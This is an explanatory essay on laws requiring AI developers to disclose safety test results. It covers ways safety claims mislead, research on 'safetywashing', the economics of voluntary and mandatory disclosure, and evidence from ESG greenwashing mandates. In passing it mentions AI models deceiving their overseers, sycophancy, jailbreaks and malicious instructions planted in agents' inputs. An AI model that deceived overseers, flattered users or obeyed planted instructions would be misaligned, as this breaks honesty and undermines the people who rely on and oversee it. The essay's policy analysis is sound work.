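# Mandatory Disclosure of AI Safety Test Results and Misleading Safety Claims

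## What makes a safety claim misleading, and what could a disclosure duty change?

Developers of the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. For years each developer decided alone which tests to run and how much to tell the public about the results. Governments have begun to regulate some of these decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, lists new laws including the European Union's AI Act, South Korea's framework act on AI and California's SB 53, which requires transparency about developers' safety policies and about incidents. Some of the new rules also forbid developers to mislead people about risk. Whether either kind of rule makes developers' statements more truthful depends on what is wrong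 with the statements, which can mislead in many ways without being false.

### Tests, reports and claims

A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things an AI model can or tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or extra training. For example, a model that fails a hacking task in a chat window alone may complete it with a command line and several attempts. Results also depend on whether testers examine the model without its safeguards (pre-mitigation results) or as released with them (post-mitigation results).

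Developers publish these results mainly in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and report its capabilities, safety evaluations and safeguards. System cards are also called model cards or, as in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), model reports. The tests follow from a safety framework, the developer's standing policy on which capabilities count as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when they appear. The core of a framework is usually an if-then commitment. If tests find that a model could meaningfully help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds security measures, restricts deployment and monitors use. At least 12 companies had such a framework by November 2025, according to that month's update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Unlike operators in aviation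 or nuclear power, AI developers rarely set explicit numerical limits on risk in these policies, so deciding how to act on a test score remains largely a matter of judgement.

Most problems arise in the step from a test result to a safety claim. Suppose a system card reports that a model refused 98 of 100 requests for help with weapons. This test result is true if the testers counted correctly. To go from it to the safety claim that "the model is safe to release", the developer has to assume that the 100 requests resemble what real attackers would type, that the grader recognised harmful answers, that two failures in a hundred are tolerable, and that the test covered every serious danger.

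Each assumption can fail. On grading, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the case of an AI agent that "achieves 82%" on a benchmark. The figure does not establish that the agent has 82% of the intended ability, because for the five widely used benchmark set-ups under review nobody has assessed, in a form the paper's model can use, whether the grading captures that ability. On tolerable failure, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how often such requests occur in real use. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Users ask for sexual content over a hundred times as often, however, and the formula then gives about one unrefused request in 90,000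 queries for self-harm and about one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower frequency for sexual content, which its own inputs do not yield.)

The wording of a claim can also make it misleading. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between absolute claims that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose and marginal claims that it is at least as safe as an earlier version or competitor. Marginal claims need less evidence, but they can be true even if both systems are unsafe.

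### Six ways to mislead

A safety claim is any statement by a developer about how risky a model is or how well the developer manages its risks, whether it stands in a system card, a blog post or an interview. It misleads if it leaves a reasonable reader with a false belief. The developer's intent does not enter into this definition, and most of the ways to mislead require no untrue sentence. (The examples that follow are invented.)

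The exception is a false statement, such as "Independent experts tested the model for biological risk" when only employees did. This is the easiest fault to define, and it is risky to commit because there may be records that disprove the claim.

Selective disclosure means publishing favourable results and withholding others. For example, a developer could run four hacking tests and truthfully write that the model "failed all three hacking tests in this report", leaving out the fourth, which the model passed. A developer could also publish a model's score with its safety filters on and withhold the score with them off.

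A safety claim can also mislead by being vague. Nobody can refute a claim like "We tested the model extensively and take its risks seriously", because nobody can say what would make it untrue. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. About three quarters had some safety-specific content, but it was frequently just lines such as "may generate harmful content", which sound candid but leave out what anyone tested and which attacks got past the safeguards.

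An unsupported inference draws a conclusion that a true result does not justify, such as "The model refused 98% of the harmful requests in our benchmark, so it is safe for the public." Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and object that current language confuses resistance to specific prompts with safety in general. They found that 79% of the benchmarks rely on pass-or-fail rates, which count trivial and catastrophic failures the same.

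A single accurate test result can mislead readers about a model's safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran several safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through software tools) on models released in 2024 and 2025. On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models. But when the same model judged records of other agents' behaviour in a benchmark called R-Judge, it labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe. On a third benchmark, it resisted only about a third of the malicious instructions that testers had planted in the material it was given. A developer could truthfully advertise the AgentHarm score and leave out the other two results.

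R-Judge has a further weakness in its headline measure, F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 2π/(1+π). With π at 52.7%, it scores 0.690 and beats five of the 21 tested models, although all five could to some degree tell safe from unsafe. The benchmarks measure different behaviours, and it is a mistake to treat any one of them as a measure of "safety" as a whole. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are invalid.

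A safety claim can also mislead because the test result is outdated. For example, a developer might say "Our tests found no serious hacking ability" about a model that it has since given web access and better tools. The best measurements of this problem cover academic papers, not developers. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compares the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best model available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index of general capability, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that give test dates, the median gap was 3.52 points, so the size of the lag is less certain than its existence. The paper estimates that just over half of the abstracts nonetheless draw conclusions about "AI" as a whole. Developers test their own newest models, so their results probably lag less. But they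 also update their products continually, and an old test of a dangerous ability will tend to understate that ability in the current product.

Finally, silence can mislead when readers take it as reassurance, as when a system card covers biological and cyber risk at length but doesn't mention whether the model deceives its overseers. Unlike selective disclosure, which requires a result to withhold, silence may mean that nobody ran the test. The available tests make such gaps likely. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 cover only known, predefined risks, and just 72 include an explicit account of what they leave out. Much of the economics of disclosure depends on whether readers find silence reassuring or treat it as a warning, which is still an open question.

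### Two meanings of safetywashing

Critics of developers' claims often use the word safetywashing, which has two senses. In the broad sense, it means making a product or a company look safer than it is. This sense comes from posts on AI safety forums, whose writers modelled the word on greenwashing. A standard example of greenwashing is the hotel notice that asks guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, when doing so also saves the hotel laundry costs. All six faults can contribute to safetywashing in the broad sense, and so can conduct that involves no test result, such as setting up a safety team, presenting it to journalists and giving it little power. Forum writers disagree about whether the word implies intent. Some reserve it for deliberate deception, while others think that most of it comes from people who have sincerely persuaded themselves of claims that benefit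 them. Legislators need not settle this, since they can define a misleading statement by its effect on the audience.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave the word its narrower meaning of presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. They tested whether safety benchmarks merely track how capable a model is. To do this, they collected a few dozen language models' scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, and extracted the single dimension along which the models differed most. This dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models, and each model's position on it served as its capabilities score. For each safety benchmark, they then computed the rank correlation between the models' safety scores and capabilities scores. For comparison, ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

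Several well-known safety benchmarks exceeded that. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues estimated that around half of safety benchmarks have this problem. By contrast, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) had a weak negative correlation with capability. More capable models also did markedly worse on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and knew more that could help in making weapons.

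Because TruthfulQA scores correlate highly with general capability, a developer who trains a bigger model and announces its higher score as progress on safety is drawing an unsupported inference from a true result. Truthfulness is still a valuable property, and Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. The models they tested are now old, and the figures for particular benchmarks may have changed, but Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in later models. On R-Judge, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated strongly with a general knowledge test (+0.71), while the ability to recognise harmless records hardly did (+0.16). Whether a benchmark appears to measure capability can therefore depend on which of its scores the developer reports.

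### Four instruments

Law can address all this in at least four ways, which are easily confused because all of them get called transparency. A duty to test requires the developer to run evaluations but does not by itself require it to share the results. A duty to publish makes the results public, while a duty to report gives them to a regulator, usually in confidence. A ban on misleading statements requires no particular action but penalizes certain claims. Actual statutes mix these approaches, and their effect depends heavily on their exact wording. The table shows what each approach could cover if legislators drafted it well.

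| Fault | Duty to test | Duty to publish results | Duty to report to a regulator | Ban on misleading statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | No | Partly: outsiders get figures to compare | Partly: officials can compare public and private accounts | Yes |
| Selective disclosure | No | Yes, if the duty covers every relevant test | Yes, but only officials see the rest | Partly: where the omission makes a statement misleading |
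| Vagueness | No | Yes, if the duty specifies the contents | Partly: officials can ask for detail | Rarely |
| Unsupported inference | Partly: new tests may fill the gap | Partly: experts can see the gap | Partly: officials can see the gap | Yes in principle, though hard to prove |
| Outdated result | Yes, if changes trigger new tests | Partly: dates and versions expose it | Partly: dates and versions expose it | Partly: where the developer presents it as current |
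| Silence | Partly: only where nobody had tested | Yes, for the topics the duty covers | Only for officials | No, if the developer says nothing |

A developer can comply with a ban on misleading safety claims by saying less about safety. A duty to publish test results prevents that silence, but on its own it still lets the developer fill the required pages with generalities or with results chosen because they look good. The two rules work better together because publication gives others material for checking the developer's claims.

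Reporting to a regulator looks weaker in the table because the public doesn't see the results. But it avoids publishing details of weapons-related evaluations that could help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, describes a compromise in which the developer leaves sensitive details out of the public report, gives them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report.

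### What would count as working

Supporters of disclosure duties may want any of four results: developers make fewer misleading claims, outsiders catch more of them, readers become better informed, or products become safer. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, and the first two are especially easy to confuse. For example, developers might make 100 misleading claims a year, of which outsiders discover ten. After a disclosure law, developers might make 80, and outsiders, who now have data to check against, might discover 40. Recorded cases would quadruple even though the number of misleading claims fell by a fifth. This rise in the share of misleading claims that outsiders discover is a detection effect, and anyone who counts only scandals or fines will mistake it for an increase in misleading claims.

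Publishing more information does not automatically make readers better informed. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that mandated disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform their intended readers and may crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues answer that the readers of model documentation are technically capable developers, not ordinary consumers. That is a fair reply for the documents they studied. It is less convincing for public safety reports, which are also supposed to serve journalists, legislators and members of the public who want to know whether a new model is dangerous.

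A disclosure duty may not make products safer. A developer can accurately report that its model is good at helping people build weapons and still release it if no other rule prevents this. But having to publish a bad result may lead the developer to fix the problem first, as many supporters of disclosure hope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that, as of February 2026, it was too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements would affect developers' risk management or actual harm.

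## Why would a developer not disclose its test results without being made to?

A law that requires developers to publish their test results adds nothing if they would publish them anyway, and a well-known economic argument holds that they would. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set it out in a 1981 paper about sellers who know more than buyers do about the quality of their goods. If a seller can prove how good its product is, buyers will take a refusal as a sign that the product is bad, so almost every seller will prefer to disclose. Economists call this unravelling. Much of the later research explains why it fails in practice, which matters to legislators because the right remedy depends on the cause.

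### How unravelling works

Suppose five developers have each tested a model and hold private safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, where higher is safer. Readers know the five scores but not which developer has which. If a developer doesn't disclose its score, readers credit it with the average score of all the developers that haven't disclosed. Each developer wants to be credited with the highest score it can get.

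| Round | Scores still private | Credit for silence | Who publishes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | The developers with 80 and 100 |
| 2 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | The developer with 60 |
| 3 | 20, 40 | 30 | The developer with 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | Nobody |

At the start, silence earns everyone 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 gain by publishing. This lowers the average of the others to 40. The developer with 60, who had nothing to gain before, now publishes too, and then so does the one with 40. Only the worst developer stays silent, and readers can work out its score. (Developers who can follow this reasoning would all publish at once. The rounds only show why no other outcome is stable.)

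Smith gives the general proof to students at Stanford in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. If every developer scoring below some cut-off stays silent, outsiders will assume that a silent developer has the average of the scores below the cut-off, which must be lower than the cut-off. A developer just under the cut-off would therefore do better by publishing, and this is true of any cut-off above the lowest possible score.

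The argument needs several assumptions:

- Readers know that every developer has a result.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Developers cannot publish false results.
- Readers draw the right conclusion from silence.
- Developers care only about looking safe, and everyone agrees on which results look safe.
- Each developer has one result, from a test that it did not choose.

AI testing can violate every one of them.

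### When nobody knows whether a test exists

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that readers know a result exists. In his model, a company may have no information and cannot prove that it has none, so readers cannot distinguish it from a company that is silent because it has bad news.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a developer's score, if it ran the test, is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and that there is a one-half chance that it never ran the test. Let T be the cut-off below which developers withhold their scores. The silent developers are of two kinds. Half of all developers ran no test, and their models would have scored 50 on average. A further share of ½ × T/100 ran the test, scored below T and said nothing, and their average score is T/2. The credit for silence is the weighted average of the two groups:

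(½ × 50 + ½ × T/100 × T/2) ÷ (½ + ½ × T/100)

A developer that scores exactly T must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this credit must equal T. Multiplying out gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is T = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41.4. Developers therefore withhold results below this threshold.

Readers are right to expect a silent developer's model to score 41 on average, but they cannot tell which silent developers are hiding results. About 71% never ran the test, and their models would average 50. The other 29% are hiding results that average 21. Readers therefore give the developers hiding results too much credit and those that never ran the test too little.

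Smith proves that the cut-off rises with the chance that no test exists. If that chance is p, the cut-off in this example is 100√p/(1 + √p). It is 24 when p is 10%, and still 9 when p is 1%. Silence is strong evidence of a bad result only if readers are nearly certain that the developer ran a test.

Knowing which tests exist is therefore valuable even without the scores. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that the cut-off for disclosure falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a company has received information. By the same logic, a public list of the tests a developer has run should lead the developer to disclose some of the scores it would otherwise withhold.

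The timing of a disclosure can also suggest that a developer had been withholding a result. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe cases where investors learn bad news from another source and managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared. For example, a developer with a score of 35 stays silent while outsiders assume that a silent developer's score is 41. Outside researchers then break the safeguards of its model, and the assumed score drops to 25. Publishing the 35 would now improve the developer's standing, so a reassuring result that appears just after a scandal may be one the developer already had.

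The same problem arises when readers know that a developer has run some tests but not how many. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a common theme in this research, which is that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and its holder cannot prove that there is no more. The paper also discusses a 2011 model by Wioletta Dziuda in which some people disclose honestly and others strategically. The strategic ones have a reason to report some seemingly unfavourable evidence, since this makes them look honest. A few bad results in a system card are therefore weak evidence that the developer has published all its bad results.

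How well Dye's model fits AI depends on the danger being tested for. Smith suggests using the model where outsiders cannot tell whether a company has verifiable results, as with drug trials, and explaining silence by the costs of disclosure where managers plainly have the information. A developer whose safety framework promises tests for help with biological weapons cannot credibly claim that it hasn't run them. But if a developer says nothing about whether its model deceives its overseers, readers may not know whether it has tested for this.

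### When publishing is costly

A developer may withhold a result because publishing is expensive, even if everyone knows the result exists. The standard model is Robert Verrecchia's, from 1983. Suppose that developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that publishing costs the equivalent of c points of credit, and that developers withhold scores below some cut-off T. At the cut-off, publishing earns T − c and silence earns T/2, the average of the withheld scores. The two must be equal, so the cut-off is 2c. With a cost of 10 points, developers withhold scores below 20, and with a cost of 50 or more, nobody publishes.

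*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which describes a test of resistance to jailbreaks, identifies two risks of publishing safety tests. Exact prompts and reusable templates make misuse easier, and publishing the prompts spoils the benchmark because it is then hard to show that a later model was not trained on them. The document recommends a compromise like STREAM's, with aggregate results for the public and controlled access to the details for authorised reviewers and affected organisations. Both risks come almost entirely from the prompts and methods, so they are a good reason to withhold those but a poor reason to withhold the scores.

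Disclosure can also reduce profits by increasing competition. In a model that the economist V. Joseph Hotz helped develop, companies sell products that differ in several respects to customers with different tastes. Better information can make these customers more sensitive to price, which pushes companies to compete harder. Even a company with a good product may then prefer not to disclose, although disclosure is free.

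A disclosure can also alert people to a danger they had never considered. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist, some of whose customers do not know that a harmful side effect is possible. The larger the share of unaware customers, the less likely the company is to disclose. An AI developer is in a similar position if most of its customers have never heard that models can deceive their overseers. Publishing even a fairly good result on deception would alert them to the risk.

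These models predict that companies hide bad news, yet Smith notes that managers often disclose it. They may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear a lawsuit if they keep quiet. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) allows for this by treating the cost of disclosure as private, variable and possibly negative, so that some companies gain from disclosing. Uncertainty about the cost can then lead companies to disclose bad news systematically. AI developers have a further motive that makers of dangerous toys lack, since a high score on a hacking test is bad news about safety but also advertises a capable model. A developer may willingly publish such a result and still withhold evidence that its safeguards fail, because that evidence has no promotional value.

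### When readers are not sceptical enough

Unravelling also depends on readers who treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to another player, the receiver, or show nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, while senders earned more the higher it was. Senders could not lie, showing the number cost nothing, and receivers knew that there was always a number. Under these conditions, the theory predicts that senders will show every number except perhaps 1.

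The senders showed their favourable numbers and withheld the unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about hidden numbers. For instance, if receivers guess 2.5 when a number is hidden, a sender with a 2 earns more by hiding it. The experiment's design removes the other explanations for silence, so senders likely earned more by withholding because receivers were not sceptical enough.

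The players lacked scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback. This is a serious problem for AI safety because readers of a system card almost never learn what the developer left out, so they have few chances to correct their guesses. Specialists may interpret silence better than the players did, but there is little reason to expect the general public to do so. Policymakers should help customers understand what silence means, according to a column about the experiment on VoxEU, a site where economists present their research.

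Readers' hopes can make the problem worse. In *Externalities and the Regulatory Role of Information Disclosure in Markets*, Manili (2022) models companies that choose what to disclose about the environmental effects of their products. Their customers engage in wishful thinking, believing the most agreeable story they can still rationalise.

*Silent Greenwashing*, Manili's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, uses a yogurt in a French supermarket to show why sellers stay silent and how their silence misleads shoppers. The label says "Organic yogurt" but does not say where the milk comes from. French shoppers prefer local milk for ecological reasons, so a sophisticated shopper reasons that the seller would have mentioned French milk and that this milk must be foreign. A naive shopper optimistically assumes it is French. Because silence may fool naive shoppers, sellers of Spanish milk and of New Zealand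 milk both have a reason to stay silent. The sophisticated shopper therefore cannot tell which it is and assumes Spain, the nearest country that silence does not rule out. If the milk is from New Zealand, the label has misled both shoppers without stating anything false.

This weakens the market for clean products. Naive shoppers believe they are comparing French milk with French milk, and they buy the cheaper yogurt. Sophisticated shoppers think they are comparing French with Spanish, and they may not pay as large a premium for the French yogurt as they would if they knew the truth. Producers of clean goods therefore earn less from being clean and have less reason to improve.

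Manili's argument relies on shoppers getting no feedback, because the origin of the milk does not change its taste. Similarly, a customer who uses a chatbot to write emails will never notice whether it could also help someone make a pathogen. Like the shoppers, some readers of a system card that omits a test for deception may assume a good result and others a mediocre one, when the truth is worse than either. Manili concludes that governments should make environmental disclosure mandatory. Manili's model gives a reason to expect that this would help, but the size of the effect is an empirical question, which researchers have tried to answer with data on sustainability reporting.

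### What a publication duty leaves open

A duty to publish could address all these failures, since it requires companies to release bad results whatever readers believe, but companies can break it. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that a company under such a duty still weighs what it would lose by obeying against the penalty it risks by keeping quiet.

The fine for withholding a result must be large to make developers disclose every result. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. In the earlier example, where half of the developers have no test, an expected penalty worth 10 points of credit lowers the cut-off for disclosure only from 41 to about 32. The expected penalty must reach 50 points before developers disclose every result. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the fine must be worth 500 points, five times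 the difference between the best and worst possible scores.

Legislators may also limit the duty to alarming results. Franke and Simons (2023) analyse an imperfectly enforced rule that requires disclosure only from companies whose value falls below a threshold. Low-value companies disclose because the rule requires it, high-value companies disclose voluntarily, and those in the middle disclose nothing. Similarly, if an AI law required reports only when a model crossed a danger threshold, the public could hear about the clearly dangerous and clearly safe models but learn little about those just short of the threshold.

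A developer can also technically comply with the disclosure duty while choosing a test that makes its model look good. Suppose an unsafe model has a probability p of looking safe on any one test, and k independent tests are available. The chance that it looks unsafe on all of them is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that it looks safe on at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.3, that chance is 30% with one test, 66% with three and 97% with ten.

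Readers learn almost nothing from a good test result if they know the developer chose which result to publish. Suppose they start out thinking that a model is as likely to be safe as not, and that a safe model looks safe on 90% of tests and an unsafe one on 30%. If the model looks safe on a single test that a regulator fixed in advance, they should raise their estimate that it is safe to 75%. If the developer chose the best of ten results, they should raise it to only about 51%. Publishing all ten would in most cases show whether the model is safe, since a safe model would look safe on about nine tests and an unsafe one on about three.

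The formula overstates the danger when tests are similar. If all ten measured exactly the same thing, the chance would stay at 30%. But safety benchmarks can give very different results for the same model, as AgentHarm and two others did for the small Llama model. A developer can also turn one benchmark into many tests by varying the elicitation, for instance by giving the model weaker tools or fewer attempts.

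A duty to publish every test would stop a developer from running ten and reporting one, but the developer could still guess which test would make its model look good and run only that one. Informal trials make such guesses easier, so the duty's effect depends heavily on whether the law counts those trials as tests.

The choice of test also affects how informative a published result is. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies sellers who choose both the test and what to disclose, and finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A pass doesn't show whether a product barely met the standard or met it easily. Similarly, the statement that an AI model "did not reach our threshold for concern" doesn't show how close it came. In the paper's analysis, a planner could improve matters by raising the standard. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary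 Disclosure* (2022) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about letting the examined party choose the test. Even when testing becomes almost free, that party picks the equilibrium test that is worst for everyone concerned.

### Could a duty to publish reduce testing?

The most serious objection to requiring developers to publish test results is that it may discourage them from testing at all. A company that must publish whatever it finds can avoid publishing bad results by not testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes this as a paradox: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose."

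Suppose testing is free. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller tested its product and disliked the result. The seller gains nothing by not testing, so it may as well test and disclose. When disclosure is mandatory and buyers trust the law to work, they conclude that a silent seller hasn't tested, and they treat its product as average. A seller that fears a bad result can then safely choose not to test.

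Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, extend the argument to tests that cost money. In their model, each company makes a product that may harm its customers, and can learn how much harm to expect by paying for a test, whose cost differs from company to company. They show that companies always gain more from testing when disclosure is voluntary, because a duty to disclose removes two incentives to test. Without the duty, a company that tests can hide a bad result, and one that does not test suffers because customers suspect it of hiding something.

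In the 0-to-100 example, a developer that has not tested gets 41 points under voluntary disclosure. If it tests, it has a 59% chance of scoring above 41, in which case it publishes the score and gains 29 points on average. It can hide anything lower, so the test is worth about 17 points. (For the example to be consistent, the test must cost half of the developers more than this.) Under a disclosure duty that works perfectly, a developer gets 50 points if it has not tested and can expect 50 on average if it has, so the test is worth nothing to it and no developer pays for one.

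In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing is still worth something to a company that must disclose the results, because knowing how risky its product is helps it set a better price. But testing tends to be worth less to the company than to society, and exactly half as much when the demand curve is a straight line. Companies under a disclosure duty are therefore likely to test too little. Society may be better off with or without the duty, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for telling which.

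Their case for voluntary disclosure depends on the extra tests showing that some products are safer than customers feared, so that customers buy products they would otherwise have avoided. Companies still hide results that are bad enough. This is a real benefit for a maker of lawnmowers, but it does much less for AI safety, where the main purpose of disclosure is to reveal dangers. On the other hand, a company in the model decides how carefully to make its product before it learns the test result, so it never uses the result to fix anything. An AI developer can retrain its system or strengthen the safeguards after a bad test. If it would do so even when the result stays secret, losing the test does more damage than the model implies.

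The objection also depends on who pays for the harm. Under strict liability, where a company must compensate victims however careful it was, customers don't need to know the risk, and voluntary and mandatory disclosure have the same effect. If customers can also take precautions, the company even has a reason to disclose bad results, because it would otherwise pay for the accidents those precautions prevent. Under negligence, where a company pays only if it was careless, companies take just enough care to avoid liability, and the problem returns in full. This reasoning assumes that the victims are customers. The victims of an attack planned with an AI model's help may never have bought anything from the developer, and its customers may react only weakly to news of the risk. That would make safety tests less profitable whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory.

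Whether outsiders can observe the testing also matters. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes two earlier results. In a model by Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, outsiders see what kind of evidence someone gathers, and that person can prove whatever they find. Disclosure requirements then never change the set of possible outcomes. In a model by Emeric Henry, outsiders cannot see how much research was done, and a researcher may do extra work to counter the suspicion that they are disclosing selectively. A developer whose tests are hidden can therefore conceal the results, but also has a reason to test more.

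A similar trade-off arises when developers host external assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares several levels of public disclosure for these arrangements. Publishing nothing may make developers more willing to take part, but outsiders then cannot judge the quality of the review, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix serious problems.

The standard reply to the objection is that the law should require testing as well as publication. Polinsky and Shavell accept this in principle. They write that if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, it should make them disclose everything, because they could no longer avoid disclosure by staying ignorant. A duty to test would also solve Dye's problem. Once readers know that every developer must run a certain test, a missing result has no innocent explanation, and a regulator can easily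 see that it is missing. If the law names the test, developers can no longer choose the most favorable of ten tests.

Regulators need not order every test for every company. *When to Request Evidence?* (2026) studies a decision-maker who can order tests over two periods but relies on someone with their own interests to report the results. If the second round of testing depends only on whether that person reported anything in the first, they can take advantage of knowing more than they report. If it also depends on whether the news was good or bad for them, they disclose everything. This policy requires the least testing of any that achieves full disclosure and efficient decisions.

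The reply's weak point is that a regulator has to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell give examples from American product rules. Bicycle makers had to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and did not have to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers had to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but did not have to find out whether the smoke was poisonous. Bicycles and mattresses are old, simple products whose dangers regulators understand well. New AI models gain abilities that nobody has yet designed a test for, so a duty limited to named tests would leave developers free not to look for those abilities.

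## Do sustainability disclosure mandates reduce greenwashing?

Many governments require companies to report on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) record, including greenhouse-gas emissions, working conditions and the make-up of the board. One purpose of these mandates is to curb greenwashing. Countries introduced similar mandates in different years, and some introduced none, which lets researchers make comparisons that are not yet possible for AI safety. In one large study, outsiders caught more companies making misleading claims after a mandate, while other studies find that companies under a mandate exaggerate less. These findings seem to conflict, but both could be true.

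### Known cases and actual cases

Because of the detection effect, recorded cases of greenwashing can rise after a mandate even if fewer companies mislead. The number of recorded cases depends on two things:

share of companies caught = share that mislead × chance that outsiders detect it

Suppose that 10% of companies make a misleading claim in a given year and that outsiders detect 39% of those companies, so 3.9% of all companies are caught. After a mandate takes effect, the share caught rises to 5.0%. The table shows three changes, any one of which would produce this rise.

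| | Companies that mislead | Chance of detection | Companies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mandate | 10% | 39% | 3.9% |
| After, if fewer companies mislead | 8% | 62.5% | 5.0% |
| After, if only detection improves | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
| After, if more companies mislead | 12.8% | 39% | 5.0% |

Researchers can conclude that fewer companies mislead only if they know that the chance of detection rose by more than 28%. They could find out by checking a random sample of claims, whether or not anyone had complained about them. That would take a lot of work for thousands of companies, and *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct* (Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded cases instead.

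### More recorded cases after mandates

The study covers 7,939 listed companies in 53 countries from 2007 to 2021. In 27 of these countries, a government body or stock exchange made ESG reporting mandatory between 2008 and 2017. The other 26 had no such mandate in that period and serve as a control group. The study compares the change in a company's record after its country's mandate with the change over the same years at companies in the same industry that were not under a mandate.

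The cases come from RepRisk, a database of incidents reported by the media, campaign groups and other public sources. In 2019, for example, the BBC reported that a campaign group had ranked Ryanair among Europe's ten largest polluters, although the airline advertised itself as Europe's greenest. An airline can emit a lot in total and still emit little per passenger, so an entry is better understood as a public accusation than as proof that a claim was false. RepRisk's category of "misleading communication" also includes false advertising and the promotion of medicines for unapproved uses, so some of the cases may have nothing to do with sustainability.

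After a mandate, the share of companies with at least one recorded case in a year rose by about 1.1 percentage points, more than a quarter of the whole-sample average of 3.9%. (Akyildirim and colleagues write "1.1%", but their outcome is a yes-or-no variable, so the increase is in percentage points.) The number of cases per company grew even more, by about 73% of its level before the mandates. Companies in the two groups of countries had followed similar trends beforehand. The rise began in the year the mandate took effect and was still visible four years later. From the fifth year on, the estimate remains positive but is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

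The large number of companies makes the average rise look more certain than it is. A mandate applies to every company in a country at once, so a scandal or a newspaper campaign in one country can affect hundreds of observations together. About a dozen of the 27 mandates also came in 2016 under the same European directive. In the analysis that accounts for such shared shocks most strictly, the average effect is about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

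### Does the rise come from better detection?

Akyildirim and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise. Companies may have misled people more once they had to report, outsiders may have caught more of the misleading claims companies were already making, or RepRisk may have changed how it records cases. They favour the second explanation. Mandatory reports contain standard figures, which campaigners, journalists and rating agencies can compare with a company's advertising.

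To test this, they ask where the rise occurred. A company that wants to greenwash will do so where nobody is watching, they argue, so a rise in greenwashing should appear mostly at obscure companies and in countries with weak institutions. Better detection should have the opposite pattern. Most of their results fit better detection:

| Group | Change in the share of companies with a recorded case (percentage points) |
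|---|---|
| Larger companies | +2.7 |
| Smaller companies | −0.7 |
| Companies that financial analysts follow | +2.4 |
| Companies that no analyst follows | −0.2 (not significant) |
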